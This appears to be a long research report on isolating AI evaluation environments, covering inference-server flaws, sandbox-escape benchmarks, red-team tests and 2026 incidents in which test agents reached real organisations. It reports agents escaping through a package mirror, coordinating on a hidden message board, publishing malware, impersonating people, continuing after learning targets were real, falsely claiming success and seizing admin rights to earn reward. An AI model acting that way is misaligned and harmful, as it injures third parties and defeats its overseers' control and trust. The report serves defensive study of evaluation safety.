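LMDeploy, an open-source server from Shanghai AI Laboratory, did not check whether the addresses it was given pointed to internal systems. Aviatrix, a cloud security vendor, gives the flaw a severity score of 7.5 and lists versions up to 0.12.2 as affected and 0.12.3 as the fix. GitHub published the advisory on 21 April 2026. Sysdig, another security company, saw the first attack on its honeypots 12 hours and 31 minutes later. In one eight-minute session, the attacker used the server to scan the internal network behind it and targeted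 the cloud provider's metadata service, which can issue credentials to programs on a rented machine.

A flaw that allows forged requests lets the inference server relay traffic, so testers checking whether an environment is sealed have to trace every connection out of the server. In a properly sealed copy, forged requests reach only stand-ins for real services. The exception is the cloud provider's metadata service, which a machine can usually reach without internet access. Testers therefore have to block it separately or give the machine no cloud permissions an attacker could use.

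A company that rents its model may use a gateway such as LiteLLM, a popular open-source program that forwards requests to many AI providers and stores a real key for each. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities*, the security company Check Point reported in October 2026 that any user of a LiteLLM gateway older than version 1.83.9 could redirect its outgoing requests and expose those keys. In a sandbox that can connect only to the provider's API, the redirected request would fail and the key would stay inside. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* gives the flaw a score of only 5.3, although a thief could immediately use a stolen key at the owner's expense.

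### Leaks between users

An inference server saves time by sharing work between the conversations it handles. To produce each new token, a model needs intermediate results from all the earlier ones, which the server stores in a key-value cache (KV cache) instead of recomputing them. If two requests begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions, the server may reuse the first request's results for the second. This is safe only if the server always matches each request with the right results.

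*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2026) introduces a tool that sends a server many valid, overlapping requests and varies their timing. The tool found 15 potential vulnerabilities in vLLM and SGLang. Their developers confirmed ten, seven of which were failures to keep requests separate.

Zhao and colleagues tested how one of these failures affected users by giving a model maths problems with known answers. They ran each problem alone, alongside a normal request and alongside a request that triggered the flaw, with ten trials of each. The answers were stable in the first two conditions, but some changed when the problem ran alongside the trigger. The wrong answers were fluent and well structured, and responses were rarely malformed. When they replaced the trigger's text with unrelated text, the corrupted answers stayed exactly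 the same. This suggests that an attacker could use the flaw to corrupt another user's answer but not to choose what it said, and that the flaw did not directly leak the text of one request into another.

This flaw can make a security test's records inaccurate as well as compromise privacy. If testers run many evaluations at once on a shared server, a transcript could contain an answer that the model would not have given on its own, without any error appearing. Rerunning surprising results one at a time would catch some of these cases, but a tester who sends only one request at a time will never find the flaw.

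Ollama, a program for running models locally, had a flaw that let anyone who could reach the server read parts of its memory. GCVE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), published on 4 May, lists all versions before 0.17.1 as affected and warns that the memory could include API keys, system prompts and other users' conversations. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.1 and says it probably affected more than 300,000 servers.

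Inside a sandbox, such a leak exposes one invented customer's data to another. Giving each invented customer a different canary string would reveal such leaks, but not the kind of corruption Zhao and colleagues found. The API keys in the sandbox's memory, however, are real if someone copied the production settings into it.

### Exhaustion of compute

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24271* (2026), a 14 July entry from Spain's cyber security institute, describes a flaw in TensorRT-LLM that let an attacker claim graphics processor resources without limit, leaving less for other requests. It scored 6.2, lower than most of the flaws above, because the attacker cannot read or change anything.

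The effect on users can still be severe. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues had eight clients send ordinary requests to a vLLM server, which normally began to answer in about 12 milliseconds. They then added a ninth client that repeatedly sent one kind of valid but disruptive request, one at a time. Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 requests from the other clients received a first token, and half of those waited more than 18 seconds for it. The server reported no errors. Response times returned to normal when the ninth client stopped.

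They also crashed an SGLang server with a combination of requests that it accepted individually. The crash came some time after the requests that caused it, so the server's log showed mostly normal activity up to the failure. To explain such a crash, testers need the content and timing of every request, not just the last few.

A sandbox with its own graphics processors confines the damage from an attack to the test. If the sandbox shares processors with production, an attack can slow the service for real customers, and no firewall rule will prevent that. A company that rents its model has a similar problem, because tests that try to exhaust computing resources would run on the provider's live service. The company can test its own limits on request size and frequency against a stand-in for the model, but it needs the provider's permission to run exhaustion tests on the live service.

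### Tampered model files and dependencies

An attacker can sometimes exploit a server without sending it a request, because a downloaded model can include program code as well as weights, and a server without proper checks will run it. OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026), published on 21 January, describes a flaw with a severity score of 8.8 that made vLLM run code from a model's files at startup without checking whether the user had allowed it. The Nixpkgs Security Tracker lists versions from 0.10.1 up to but not including 0.14.0 as affected, and notes that the code ran before the server had handled any requests. A gateway that checks every request would therefore not have helped.

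vLLM had this kind of problem more than once. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27893*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, two of its files loaded remote code even when the user had explicitly refused it, until version 0.18.0 fixed them. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) records another flaw involving malicious models, which version 0.22.0 fixed in June. SGLang had one with a score of 9.8, as The Hacker News (2026) reported in April, and CERT/CC got no response from the project's maintainers when it tried to coordinate a fix.

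The software around the model can carry malicious code too. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM on the main public registry for Python packages, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026). A package mirror alone does not protect against this, since it would copy the malicious versions along with the good ones.

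A sandbox is a good place to open an untrusted model file for the first time. Any code in the file has no production systems to attack and, if the environment is sealed, no way to contact its author. However, the code may do nothing until it reaches a more valuable machine, so an uneventful test is weak evidence that the file is safe. If the company approves the model, it then moves the same file into production, outside the sandbox.

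### How far to trust the advisories

An advisory is good evidence that particular versions of a program had a flaw. Neither the advisory nor the severity score shows how many organisations ran those versions, how many of them were reachable from the internet, or whether anyone attacked them. The LMDeploy flaw, scored 7.5, was attacked within 13 hours, while the vLLM flaw, scored 9.8, was not on the US government's list of flaws known to be under attack, according to *vLLM 0.8.3*, an entry in a commercial scanning tool.

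That list gives stronger evidence but little detail. In June 2026 the US cyber security agency, CISA, added a LiteLLM flaw that let any user with a valid key run commands on the gateway's machine. Version 1.83.7 fixed the flaw. Help Net Security noted that no details of the attacks were available. A flaw's absence from the list is weak evidence of safety, because a listing depends on somebody noticing and reporting an attack. *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) pointed out that NEAR AI gave no CVE number or affected versions for the flaw used against it. Other SGLang users therefore could not easily tell whether they were exposed.

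Honeypots measure attacks more directly. Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoy server received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses over eight weeks in 2026. Most were scans, and 71% of the addresses sent only one request. Only 601 requests, about 2.5%, carried attack code, and they came from three addresses. All of them targeted the decoy's imitation of LiteLLM, through the same connection-testing feature that contains the flaw on CISA's list. Hammouchi and Lenzini make no claims about the internet as a whole, because they had one server in one place. A decoy also cannot show how often attacks on real servers succeed.

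Advisories over-represent popular open-source software because anyone can download, read and attack it. A long list of flaws in vLLM may mean that many people have examined it closely. The public can't inspect the servers that large AI companies run for their own models in this way, so a company that rents a model has much less information about their flaws. Even in open-source projects, many flaws remain unreported. Dong and colleagues built a tool that searches other projects for flaws similar to a known one, and it found more than 20 new vulnerabilities. Maintainers had acknowledged 11 of them by the time the paper appeared.

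Counts by type are also less exact than they look. Dong and colleagues collected 251 flaws from 597 records, many of them duplicates. CERT/CC describes an Ollama memory leak very similar to the one above under a different CVE number. OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) scores the original at 8.8, not 9.1, using a newer version of the scoring system. Shifat and colleagues found 295 advisories by searching for keywords, but 35 of them concerned packages unrelated to language models. The appliance company can use the advisories to decide which versions to avoid and which attacks to try first, but not to calculate its chance of a breach.

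## Experiments on whether isolation holds

Advisories describe sandbox flaws but do not show whether a language model could find and use them to escape. Several teams tested this in 2026 by building sandboxes with known properties, having models attack them and counting the successes. Such experiments are still rare. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, lists only six papers under escape and adversarial benchmarks.

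### Escapes from containers

The most detailed of these experiments is SandboxEscapeBench, which researchers from UK AISI and the University of Oxford published in March 2026. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) describes 18 container set-ups, each with a deliberate weakness of a publicly documented kind. Four weaknesses are in orchestration, the software that manages containers across machines. Eight are in the runtime, which creates and runs each container, and six are in the host's kernel. To succeed, a model has to read a file outside its container. Each container runs inside a virtual machine with no known vulnerabilities, so a model that gets out is still isolated from real systems.

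The model could run commands in the container, usually with administrator rights. The researchers' prompt gave it the goal of escaping but didn't identify the weakness they had planted, and nobody was monitoring the model or trying to stop it. The experiment therefore measures whether a model can escape under favourable conditions. It doesn't test whether a model would try to escape without being asked, or how well a container without a planted weakness would hold.

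The March version covered nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Each model made five attempts at each scenario, using up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. A later revision added newer models, which could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The table gives the share of successful attempts for four of the models. A security expert set the difficulty levels by estimating how long a professional would need.

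| Difficulty | Scenarios | Professional's time | GPT-5 (2.5m tokens) | Claude Opus 4.5 (2.5m) | GPT-5.5 (100m) | Claude Mythos Preview (100m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | Under 10 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 10 to 30 minutes | 100% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 41% | 41% | 66% | 86% |
| 4 | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
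| 5 | 3 | 1 to 2 hours | 0% | 14% | 47% | 87% |

The easiest scenarios are mostly misconfigurations, such as a container with far too many privileges. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a summary of the March results, warns that such mistakes are easy to make in developers' tools and hastily built prototypes. It also reports that no model solved the hardest scenarios. The paper's text says the same, but its full results list two successes in 14 attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 at level 5. Both were in a scenario where the model had found an unintended shortcut, which may explain the difference.

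Five attempts per scenario give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. At 95% confidence, a model that succeeds in all five could have a true rate as low as 57%, and one that fails all five could have a true rate as high as 43%.

Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. This pattern holds for the scenarios taken together, but a model may make no progress on a particular weakness until its budget passes some threshold. A model that fails to escape a sandbox in a short test might still escape in a longer one. Many attempts cost only around a dollar, so an attacker could afford a large number of them.

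The scores also reflect both skill and willingness. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of its attempts, about half the rate of the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training might have weakened its skills as an agent. However, GPT-5.2 stopped before using up its budget in 92% of its failed attempts, and about 46% of all its attempts contained language that looked like a refusal. Safeguards that an attacker could remove may therefore explain part of its low score. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly claimed success in 87% of the failed attempts that the researchers examined. A tester who relied on the model's own account, without checking the file's contents, would have counted many of these failures as escapes.

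During development, models found four ways out that the researchers had not intended. Although the researchers built escape tests professionally, they discovered these gaps in their own environment only because models used them. They closed each one and then searched the transcripts of successful attempts for others.

The March results were out of date within months. In the revised paper, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded in 84% of its attempts and solved every scenario at least once. Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in just over half, but Mythos Preview also had 40 times as many tokens. Mythos Preview did much better at level 5 than at level 4, so difficulty ratings based on human effort are a poor guide to what is hard for a model. Marchand and colleagues now consider the public benchmark saturated, which limits its use for comparing later models. AISI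 keeps a private set of scenarios for its own tests.

In the longer attempts, models also began to crash their sandboxes. All 14 of Mythos Preview's failures ended with an unresponsive environment, as did 47% to 65% of the failures of the three other new models. In 18 attempts, the crash took down the outer virtual machine. The researchers counted crashes as failures because in real use a crash would stop the agent and attract attention. The failures are therefore not evidence of a strong boundary, and the apparent ceiling on the newer models' scores may be partly due to their limited ability to avoid crashing the environment.

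Marchand and colleagues advise developers to assume by default that ordinary container isolation is insufficient. They also cite guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that recommends at least a virtual machine, with containers inside it.

### Escapes from virtual machines

Edera, a company that sells isolation based on virtual machines, assessed its own product against the same 18 scenarios. *Container Escape Benchmark* reports that the product blocked 16 of them and mitigated one. The remaining scenario succeeded because the operator had configured the product to share the host's files with the virtual machine. Edera ran 14 scenarios on a live system and assessed the other four on paper because they depended on software that its product does not contain.

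This result is less impressive than it looks, because the scenarios contain container weaknesses, most of which a virtual machine avoids by design. In a harder test, Edera gave Claude Opus 4.6 administrator rights inside a virtual machine, documentation of the product's design and answers to any question it asked, then told it to break out. The model tried for days and failed. Edera, which reported this failure, has a commercial interest in it, and one model's failure shows little about what a stronger model could do.

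Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), published in August by a security company, describes a more worrying result. A tester told GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model specialised in security work, to escape from an ordinary virtual machine on the tester's Linux computer. The tester updated the software after each success:

- **With the computer as it was**, the model attacked a recently disclosed flaw and crashed the host after about an hour. Trail of Bits counts this as an escape, although the attack did not fully work.
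- **With all of the Linux distribution's updates installed**, the model escaped through flaws that the software's developers had already fixed, but whose fixes had not reached the distribution.
- **With the virtual machine software rebuilt from its latest source code**, the model worked for about 12 hours and escaped using three previously unknown flaws, together with one whose fix was missing from the computer's kernel.

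The last escape used a previously unknown weakness, while SandboxEscapeBench contains only known ones. Previously unknown flaws had also contributed to an incident in OpenAI's test environment that July. Trail of Bits used one computer and did not report a number of trials, so its test gives no success rate. A single escape is still enough to prove the test's main point, that escape is possible.

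The tester then ran the model against a Firecracker micro virtual machine. The model did not escape, but it crashed the host, which would end every other test on the same machine. Trail of Bits concludes that Firecracker is a much harder target, but says the model might have succeeded with more time. It also recommends fast updates, limits on how long an agent can run and a fresh environment for each use.

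### Differences between products of the same type

A tester who chooses micro virtual machines must also choose a product. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five products on one Linux server in May, using each product's default settings. They checked whether code in the sandbox could reach 14 kernel features that past attacks had exploited. They also ran 28 checks for host details that this code could read, such as the processor model or disk serial numbers.

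| Product | Type of isolation | Risky kernel features within reach (of 14) | Checks that exposed host details (of 28) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 5 | 2 |
| E2B | Micro virtual machine (Firecracker) | 7 | 0 |
| Microsandbox | Micro virtual machine (libkrun) | 11 | 0 |
| Daytona | Container | 11 | 10 |
| Arrakis | Micro virtual machine (Cloud Hypervisor) | 12 | 1 |

These counts measure how much an attacker could try, not how often an attack would succeed. Andronchik and Lokhmakov did not attack the products, and they decline to rank them overall. Equal counts can also mean different things, because a risky feature may belong to the sandbox's own kernel in a micro virtual machine but to the host's kernel in a container.

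The age of the software may matter as much as its type. The default self-hosted version of E2B had used the same Firecracker release for 399 days, and Arrakis had gone even longer without updating its engine. GPT-5.6-Cyber used fixes that had not reached the tester's computer, so a company that installs E2B for its Firecracker isolation should check which release it gets.

### Which layer stops which attack

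Other things can go wrong besides escape. In *Testing infrastructure red teaming with abliterated models* (May 2026), the software company Red Hat tested a whole agent system that used vLLM as its inference server. The tester wrote 15 sets of attacks in six categories and sent the agent 91 hostile prompts at each of three levels of protection.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused every attack prompt, so the tester used a version of the open-weights model Qwen3.5 altered to remove its refusals. It complied with every prompt. At the lowest level of protection, the agent's tools ran in the same container as its keys. The middle level moved the tools to a separate container without keys and restricted its network access. The highest level added a classifier that screened prompts for injection.

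| Attack | No controls | Separate sandbox and network rule | Classifier added | What stopped it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theft of credentials | 50–67% | 0% | 0% | The separate sandbox |
| Taking control of the cluster | 40% | 0% | 0% | The network rule |
| Disguised prompt injection | 56% | 11% | 0% | The classifier |
| Sandbox escape | 50% | 38% | 0% | The classifier |
| Misuse of tools | 17–40% | 20–38% | 17–50% | No single control |
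| Planting instructions in the agent's memory | 25–67% | 17–25% | 33–50% | Nothing |

Moving the tools away from the keys had the clearest effect. No control stopped attacks on the agent's memory, because the agent must be able to write to it. For example, if the appliance company's assistant kept notes between conversations, an attacker could try to add a note that a certain customer always qualifies for a refund. The assistant would save it like a genuine note, without crossing any boundary. The classifier also missed a plainly worded request to read a system file and send it to an outside server, because it checks for attempts to override the model's instructions, and this request was harmful but didn't try to override them.

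The percentages are imprecise because the 91 prompts were spread over 15 sets of attacks, or about six per set, so one prompt could change a result by about 17 percentage points. This may be why attacks on memory appeared to succeed more often after the classifier was added. It is also unclear how serious some of the counted successes were. With the separate sandbox in place, 38% of escape prompts still counted as successful, but the tester separately tried eight ways of gaining administrator rights inside that sandbox and all failed.

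Red Hat was testing its own platform, so it had a reason to present the controls favourably, but it reported failures. Its network rule was meant to allow only name lookups, and the tester used that exception to send out a file's contents. The obvious correction also failed. The tester found both problems by trying to get data out, and a check of the written rule could easily have missed them.

### Egress rules and the cost of strictness

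In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) compared network rules with instructions to the model. In February, they gave an agent a secret key and asked it to summarise a web page containing hidden instructions to send the key to an outside address. Without defences, the key got out in all 30 runs. A warning in the agent's standing instructions reduced this to 20 runs. Marking the page as untrusted made no difference on its own, and with both measures the key still got out in 17 runs. With an allowlist of approved domains, the agent tried to send the key in every run, but the list blocked every attempt.

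The comparison is good evidence that a rule outside the model is more reliable than a request to the model. It is weaker evidence for allowlists in general, because the attacker's address was clearly not on the list. Lan and colleagues did not test approved destinations that an attacker could also use, as in the Claude Cowork flaw, or name lookups, which were the gap in Red Hat's rule. They also used only one model, a small one with 7 billion parameters. Some of their other results are hard to interpret. For example, when they added a filter for random-looking strings in outgoing requests, the agent stopped trying to send the key, although they do not describe telling it about the filter.

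Strict rules also make agents less effective at legitimate work. In *Permission Denied* (August 2026), Davidovich, Amar and colleagues gave 12 coding agents 89 tasks at three levels of restriction, with three attempts at each task. The strictest level combined an egress allowlist with mostly read-only files and no administrator rights. Every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and costs rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest increase in cost.

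The network rules may not have been the main cause of the drop in success rates. For the two models with published results at every level, most or all of the drop appeared when the agents lost administrator rights, while the network and files were still open. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 71.9% to 56.6% at that step, then only to 53.9% under the full set of restrictions. Grok 4.5's fell from 82.0% to 73.0%, then rose to 74.9%. With three attempts per task, differences as small as that rise could be chance.

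Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible under the strictest rules because they required something the rules prohibited. In others, the agent solved the task but the scoring program rejected the answer. Every attempt at one task failed under the strictest rules, but 81% passed once Davidovich and colleagues corrected the scoring. A tester who tightens a sandbox between tests of two models could therefore mistake the effect of the new rules for a difference in ability.

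## Test environments that failed in 2026

In the experiments above, researchers told models to escape and gave them weaknesses to find. In the 2026 incidents, models working on security exercises reached real companies and people while looking for a way to complete the exercises. Nobody had asked them to leave the test environment. The useful facts about each incident are what isolation the testers intended, which boundary failed, what the models reached and what limited the harm. Most of the evidence comes from the organisations that ran the tests, which know the details best but choose what to publish.

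### OpenAI's tests and the breach of Hugging Face

ExploitGym contains 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a specified vulnerability in software. In July 2026, OpenAI was using it to test GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, with the usual classifiers switched off. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and for collaboration between agents, and did not intend to release it. The research model took most of the actions that followed.

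Each agent was supposed to work alone in its own container. It had no direct internet access and installed software through an internal package mirror running Artifactory. Agents first got out through the mirror on 8 July, by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. The next day, another agent took control of the virtual machine hosting its container and tried to contact the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through the mirror instead.

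Agents had already used the mirror to reach the internet in May, and in late June they gained administrator control of it. After the mirror stopped working on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known vulnerable routes. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. OpenAI had repaired the mirror (M) but left its connection to the internet in place. That connection is M→W in the graph used earlier to check whether an environment is sealed.

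The mirror also failed to keep the agents apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers at the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had used the mirror as an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took no part in the messaging or the attack.

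Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, and the agents were looking there for material related to their tests. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of the production workers that process its datasets. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to having administrator access in several clusters of machines. They also took production credentials, private test data and four private code repositories. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* cites Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

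Agents also used someone's account at a second company to store stolen data, and took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public. On 19 July, agents gained control of parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect its customers' data.

OpenAI did little to limit the harm during the attack. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it with its own models. Agents had modified a private code repository at Hugging Face and proposed a change to its software, but the change never reached production. METR found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR does not know why so many ended then, so this may have been luck.

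The two investigations reached different conclusions about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that they were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring program worked. METR's three-person team spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, far too many to read, so it left much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says that it marked any redaction that mattered to its conclusions. In both accounts, the agents attacked a real company to pass a test. METR found that they joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside the scope of their tasks.

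### Breaches in Irregular's test environments

Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during capture-the-flag exercises that the testing company Irregular had built. In September, it disclosed a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs.

The exercises were meant to take place on closed networks belonging to made-up companies. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but did not list which systems were in scope. But the machines were connected to the internet because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular, so the models did not have to break through a network boundary. They got into the real organisations by basic methods, such as trying weak passwords.

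| Model | Runs | What it reached | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | A third party's machine, more credentials and one person's details | Treated the machine as part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A company with the same name as the fictional target, including its production database | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was in scope |
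| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | 15 systems that ran its malicious package, and a security company's database | Repeatedly concluded that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | 1 | One company's web application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | At first concluded that it was on a copy of the internet, then recognised its mistake and stopped |

Anthropic considered the Opus 4.7 incident the most serious in its effects. In July, it reported that the model had taken credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of production data. In September, it added that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

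In the Mythos 5 incident, the model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, while trying to reach its fictional target. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package in about an hour. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The model had no information about this company when it published the package, but the package sent back the company's credentials, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems.

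PyPI's security systems ended that attack by removing the package. The internal research model stopped its attack on its own, but when Anthropic re-ran it from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed any of the attacks as they happened. The test machines had no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems or customer data.

The fourth incident took place in January 2026, before the others. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its own target, which made the task impossible. The model tried to end the task eight times but had no working way to do so. It then looked for another solution and found the third party's machine. A working way to end the task might have prevented the incident. Anthropic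 is less concerned about this incident than the others, partly because the model had tried to stop.

Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing* quotes a statement in which Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of its models internet access, and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites people familiar with the matter who identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. One of them said that it had also changed the other company's internal systems. Meta did not name that company, and the public accounts are too brief to establish what stopped the intrusion.

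In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked about the misconfiguration, Meta's containment and monitoring, and how the company decides when to reduce a model's safeguards for a test. Meta was responsible for those decisions, whoever had configured the network. Anthropic took a similar view of its own incidents. It acknowledged that neither company had checked every route to the internet before the tests began, but it approached the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

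Two more developers had breaches in tests that Irregular ran. The programmer Simon Willison keeps a running list of such cases in *20 posts tagged "accidental-cyberattacks"* (Willison, 2026). It includes an OpenAI model that attacked a real website because the fictional target had the same name, and Google's Gemini, which got into the systems of three companies in May. Google said that Gemini stopped each time it determined that the company was real.

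Four developers had breaches while relying on the same testing company, Irregular. Developers hire outside testers partly to get an independent view, but when they all use the same tester, its mistakes affect all of them. It is unclear whether a single faulty set-up caused every breach or whether Irregular made the same kind of mistake more than once.

There may be other cases that nobody has disclosed. Google had known about its three cases since July but published nothing until *The Wall Street Journal* contacted it in September. Google explained that Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped immediately. Other testers may have avoided the problem or not yet found it. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

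### Open internet access at the UK AI Security Institute

In late July 2026, UK AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, virtual machines isolated the agents from the institute's other systems. The institute had deliberately left internet access open and had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers. It had not told the agents to keep away from real people and organisations.

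No agent broke out of the virtual machines, but agents went outside the scope of the test in 10 of the 122 runs. The institute counted 19 out-of-scope actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models stayed within scope in all 44 of their runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent rather than separate attacks.

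That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project unrelated to the test. It invented people to vouch for the code and sent messages under false names to the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agent continued after being told that its targets were real. An agent also left public messages for others on the same exercise, and later agents found them and reused the accounts it had set up. As at OpenAI, agents in separate sandboxes had found a place outside where they could exchange information.

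People outside the institute prevented most of the potential harm. A maintainer refused to accept the code. A member of the public suspected that it was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment, so the agent briefly gained access to that environment but not to the person's real systems. The institute stopped every run within an hour of the first security alert. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but noted that in several cases the agent's attempts failed only because people were vigilant.

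The test provides little evidence about how secure the institute's virtual machines are, because no agent tried to break out of them. The agents already had internet access, so they had less reason to try.

### A flaw, an error and a choice

People often call all these cases escapes, but the agents faced different obstacles.

| | OpenAI | Irregular | UK AISI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct internet access | Blocked | Open by mistake | Open by choice |
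| Cause of the incident | Unknown flaws in a permitted service | A configuration error | A decision about the design of the test |
| Barrier that agents had to defeat | Network isolation | None | None |
| Testers' own systems | Agents took over some of them | Anthropic's sensitive systems stayed out of reach | Agents did not attack them |
| What could have prevented it | Removing the mirror's connection to the internet | Testing the connection before each run | Reconsidering the need for open access |

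Only the OpenAI incident is good evidence that models can defeat a working network boundary. The agents in Irregular's environments didn't have to get past one, so those incidents are better evidence of how the models behaved once online than of their ability to escape. The UK AISI incident is also evidence about behaviour. The agents in that test were allowed to use the internet, but not to attack people through it.

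The configuration error was the easiest problem to fix. One attempt to contact an outside address from each machine would probably have revealed it. The same check would have missed the path through the mirror in OpenAI's environment, and no list of known vulnerabilities would have included the flaws that agents exploited there.

At UK AISI, a technical check would have confirmed that the network was working as planned. The institute had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models, and it acknowledged that it had not reviewed this judgment quickly enough as models became more capable. A new model can therefore make a test environment unsafe even if the environment stays the same.

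The simplicity of a failure is also a poor predictor of the harm it causes. Agents needed no skill to leave the Irregular environments, yet one run put malicious code on 15 real systems. Once an agent has internet access, the harm it does depends on its persistence and on the defences of the systems it reaches, neither of which testers can control through their network settings.

### Tasks with no solution

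Many of the agents that caused these incidents were stuck. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These were only 22% of the tasks in the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Some of the 198 tasks may be very hard rather than impossible. METR calls a task impossible if nobody could exploit the target through the specified vulnerability, and notes that test developers cannot always tell in advance whether this is the case. It found that OpenAI had unintentionally given most of the agents on the message board an impossible task. These agents all had an interest in finding a way to pass without solving their tasks, which helps explain why agents with different tasks worked together.

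The extra time agents spend on hard tasks may also be part of the explanation. OpenAI let some agents reason far more than its public products allow, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board. The 93% figure does not separate the effect of an unsolvable task from the effect of the extra time. Shorter limits would probably have reduced both effects, but would also have made the test a worse measure of what the models could achieve with a large reasoning budget.

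Training had also rewarded the research model for finding ways around obstacles. In one training task, OpenAI told an agent to set a particular time on a social media post, but the interface had no way to do this. The agent gave itself administrator rights on its test machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that such probing had increased during one of the training runs that produced the research model. A broken training task can therefore do harm long after it ends by teaching a model to work around missing tools.

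The other incidents fit the same pattern, though less closely. Opus 4.7 and Anthropic's research model both turned to the internet after failing to reach their fictional targets. The early Opus 4.6 had destroyed its target. At UK AISI, an error in some of the prompts led agents to conclude that the exercise had no solution within its scope. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the institute does not think the error fully explains their behavior.

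Checking that every task has a solution would remove one source of pressure, but this is difficult for the hardest security tests, which measure whether a model can do something nobody has yet managed. A more general precaution is to give the agent an acceptable way to give up. If the appliance company has an agent attack its support assistant and the assistant has no exploitable weakness, the most useful result is a report that the attack failed, so the agent should be able to submit that report and end the run.

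### Engineering failures and misaligned behaviour

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model act as its developers intend. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, so Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for them to treat real systems as simulated. Anthropic saw no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own.

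By September, Anthropic had changed its emphasis. It wrote that its claims about what Claude believed had been too strong, because its only evidence was what Claude had written. It now thinks the models showed two kinds of misaligned behaviour. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

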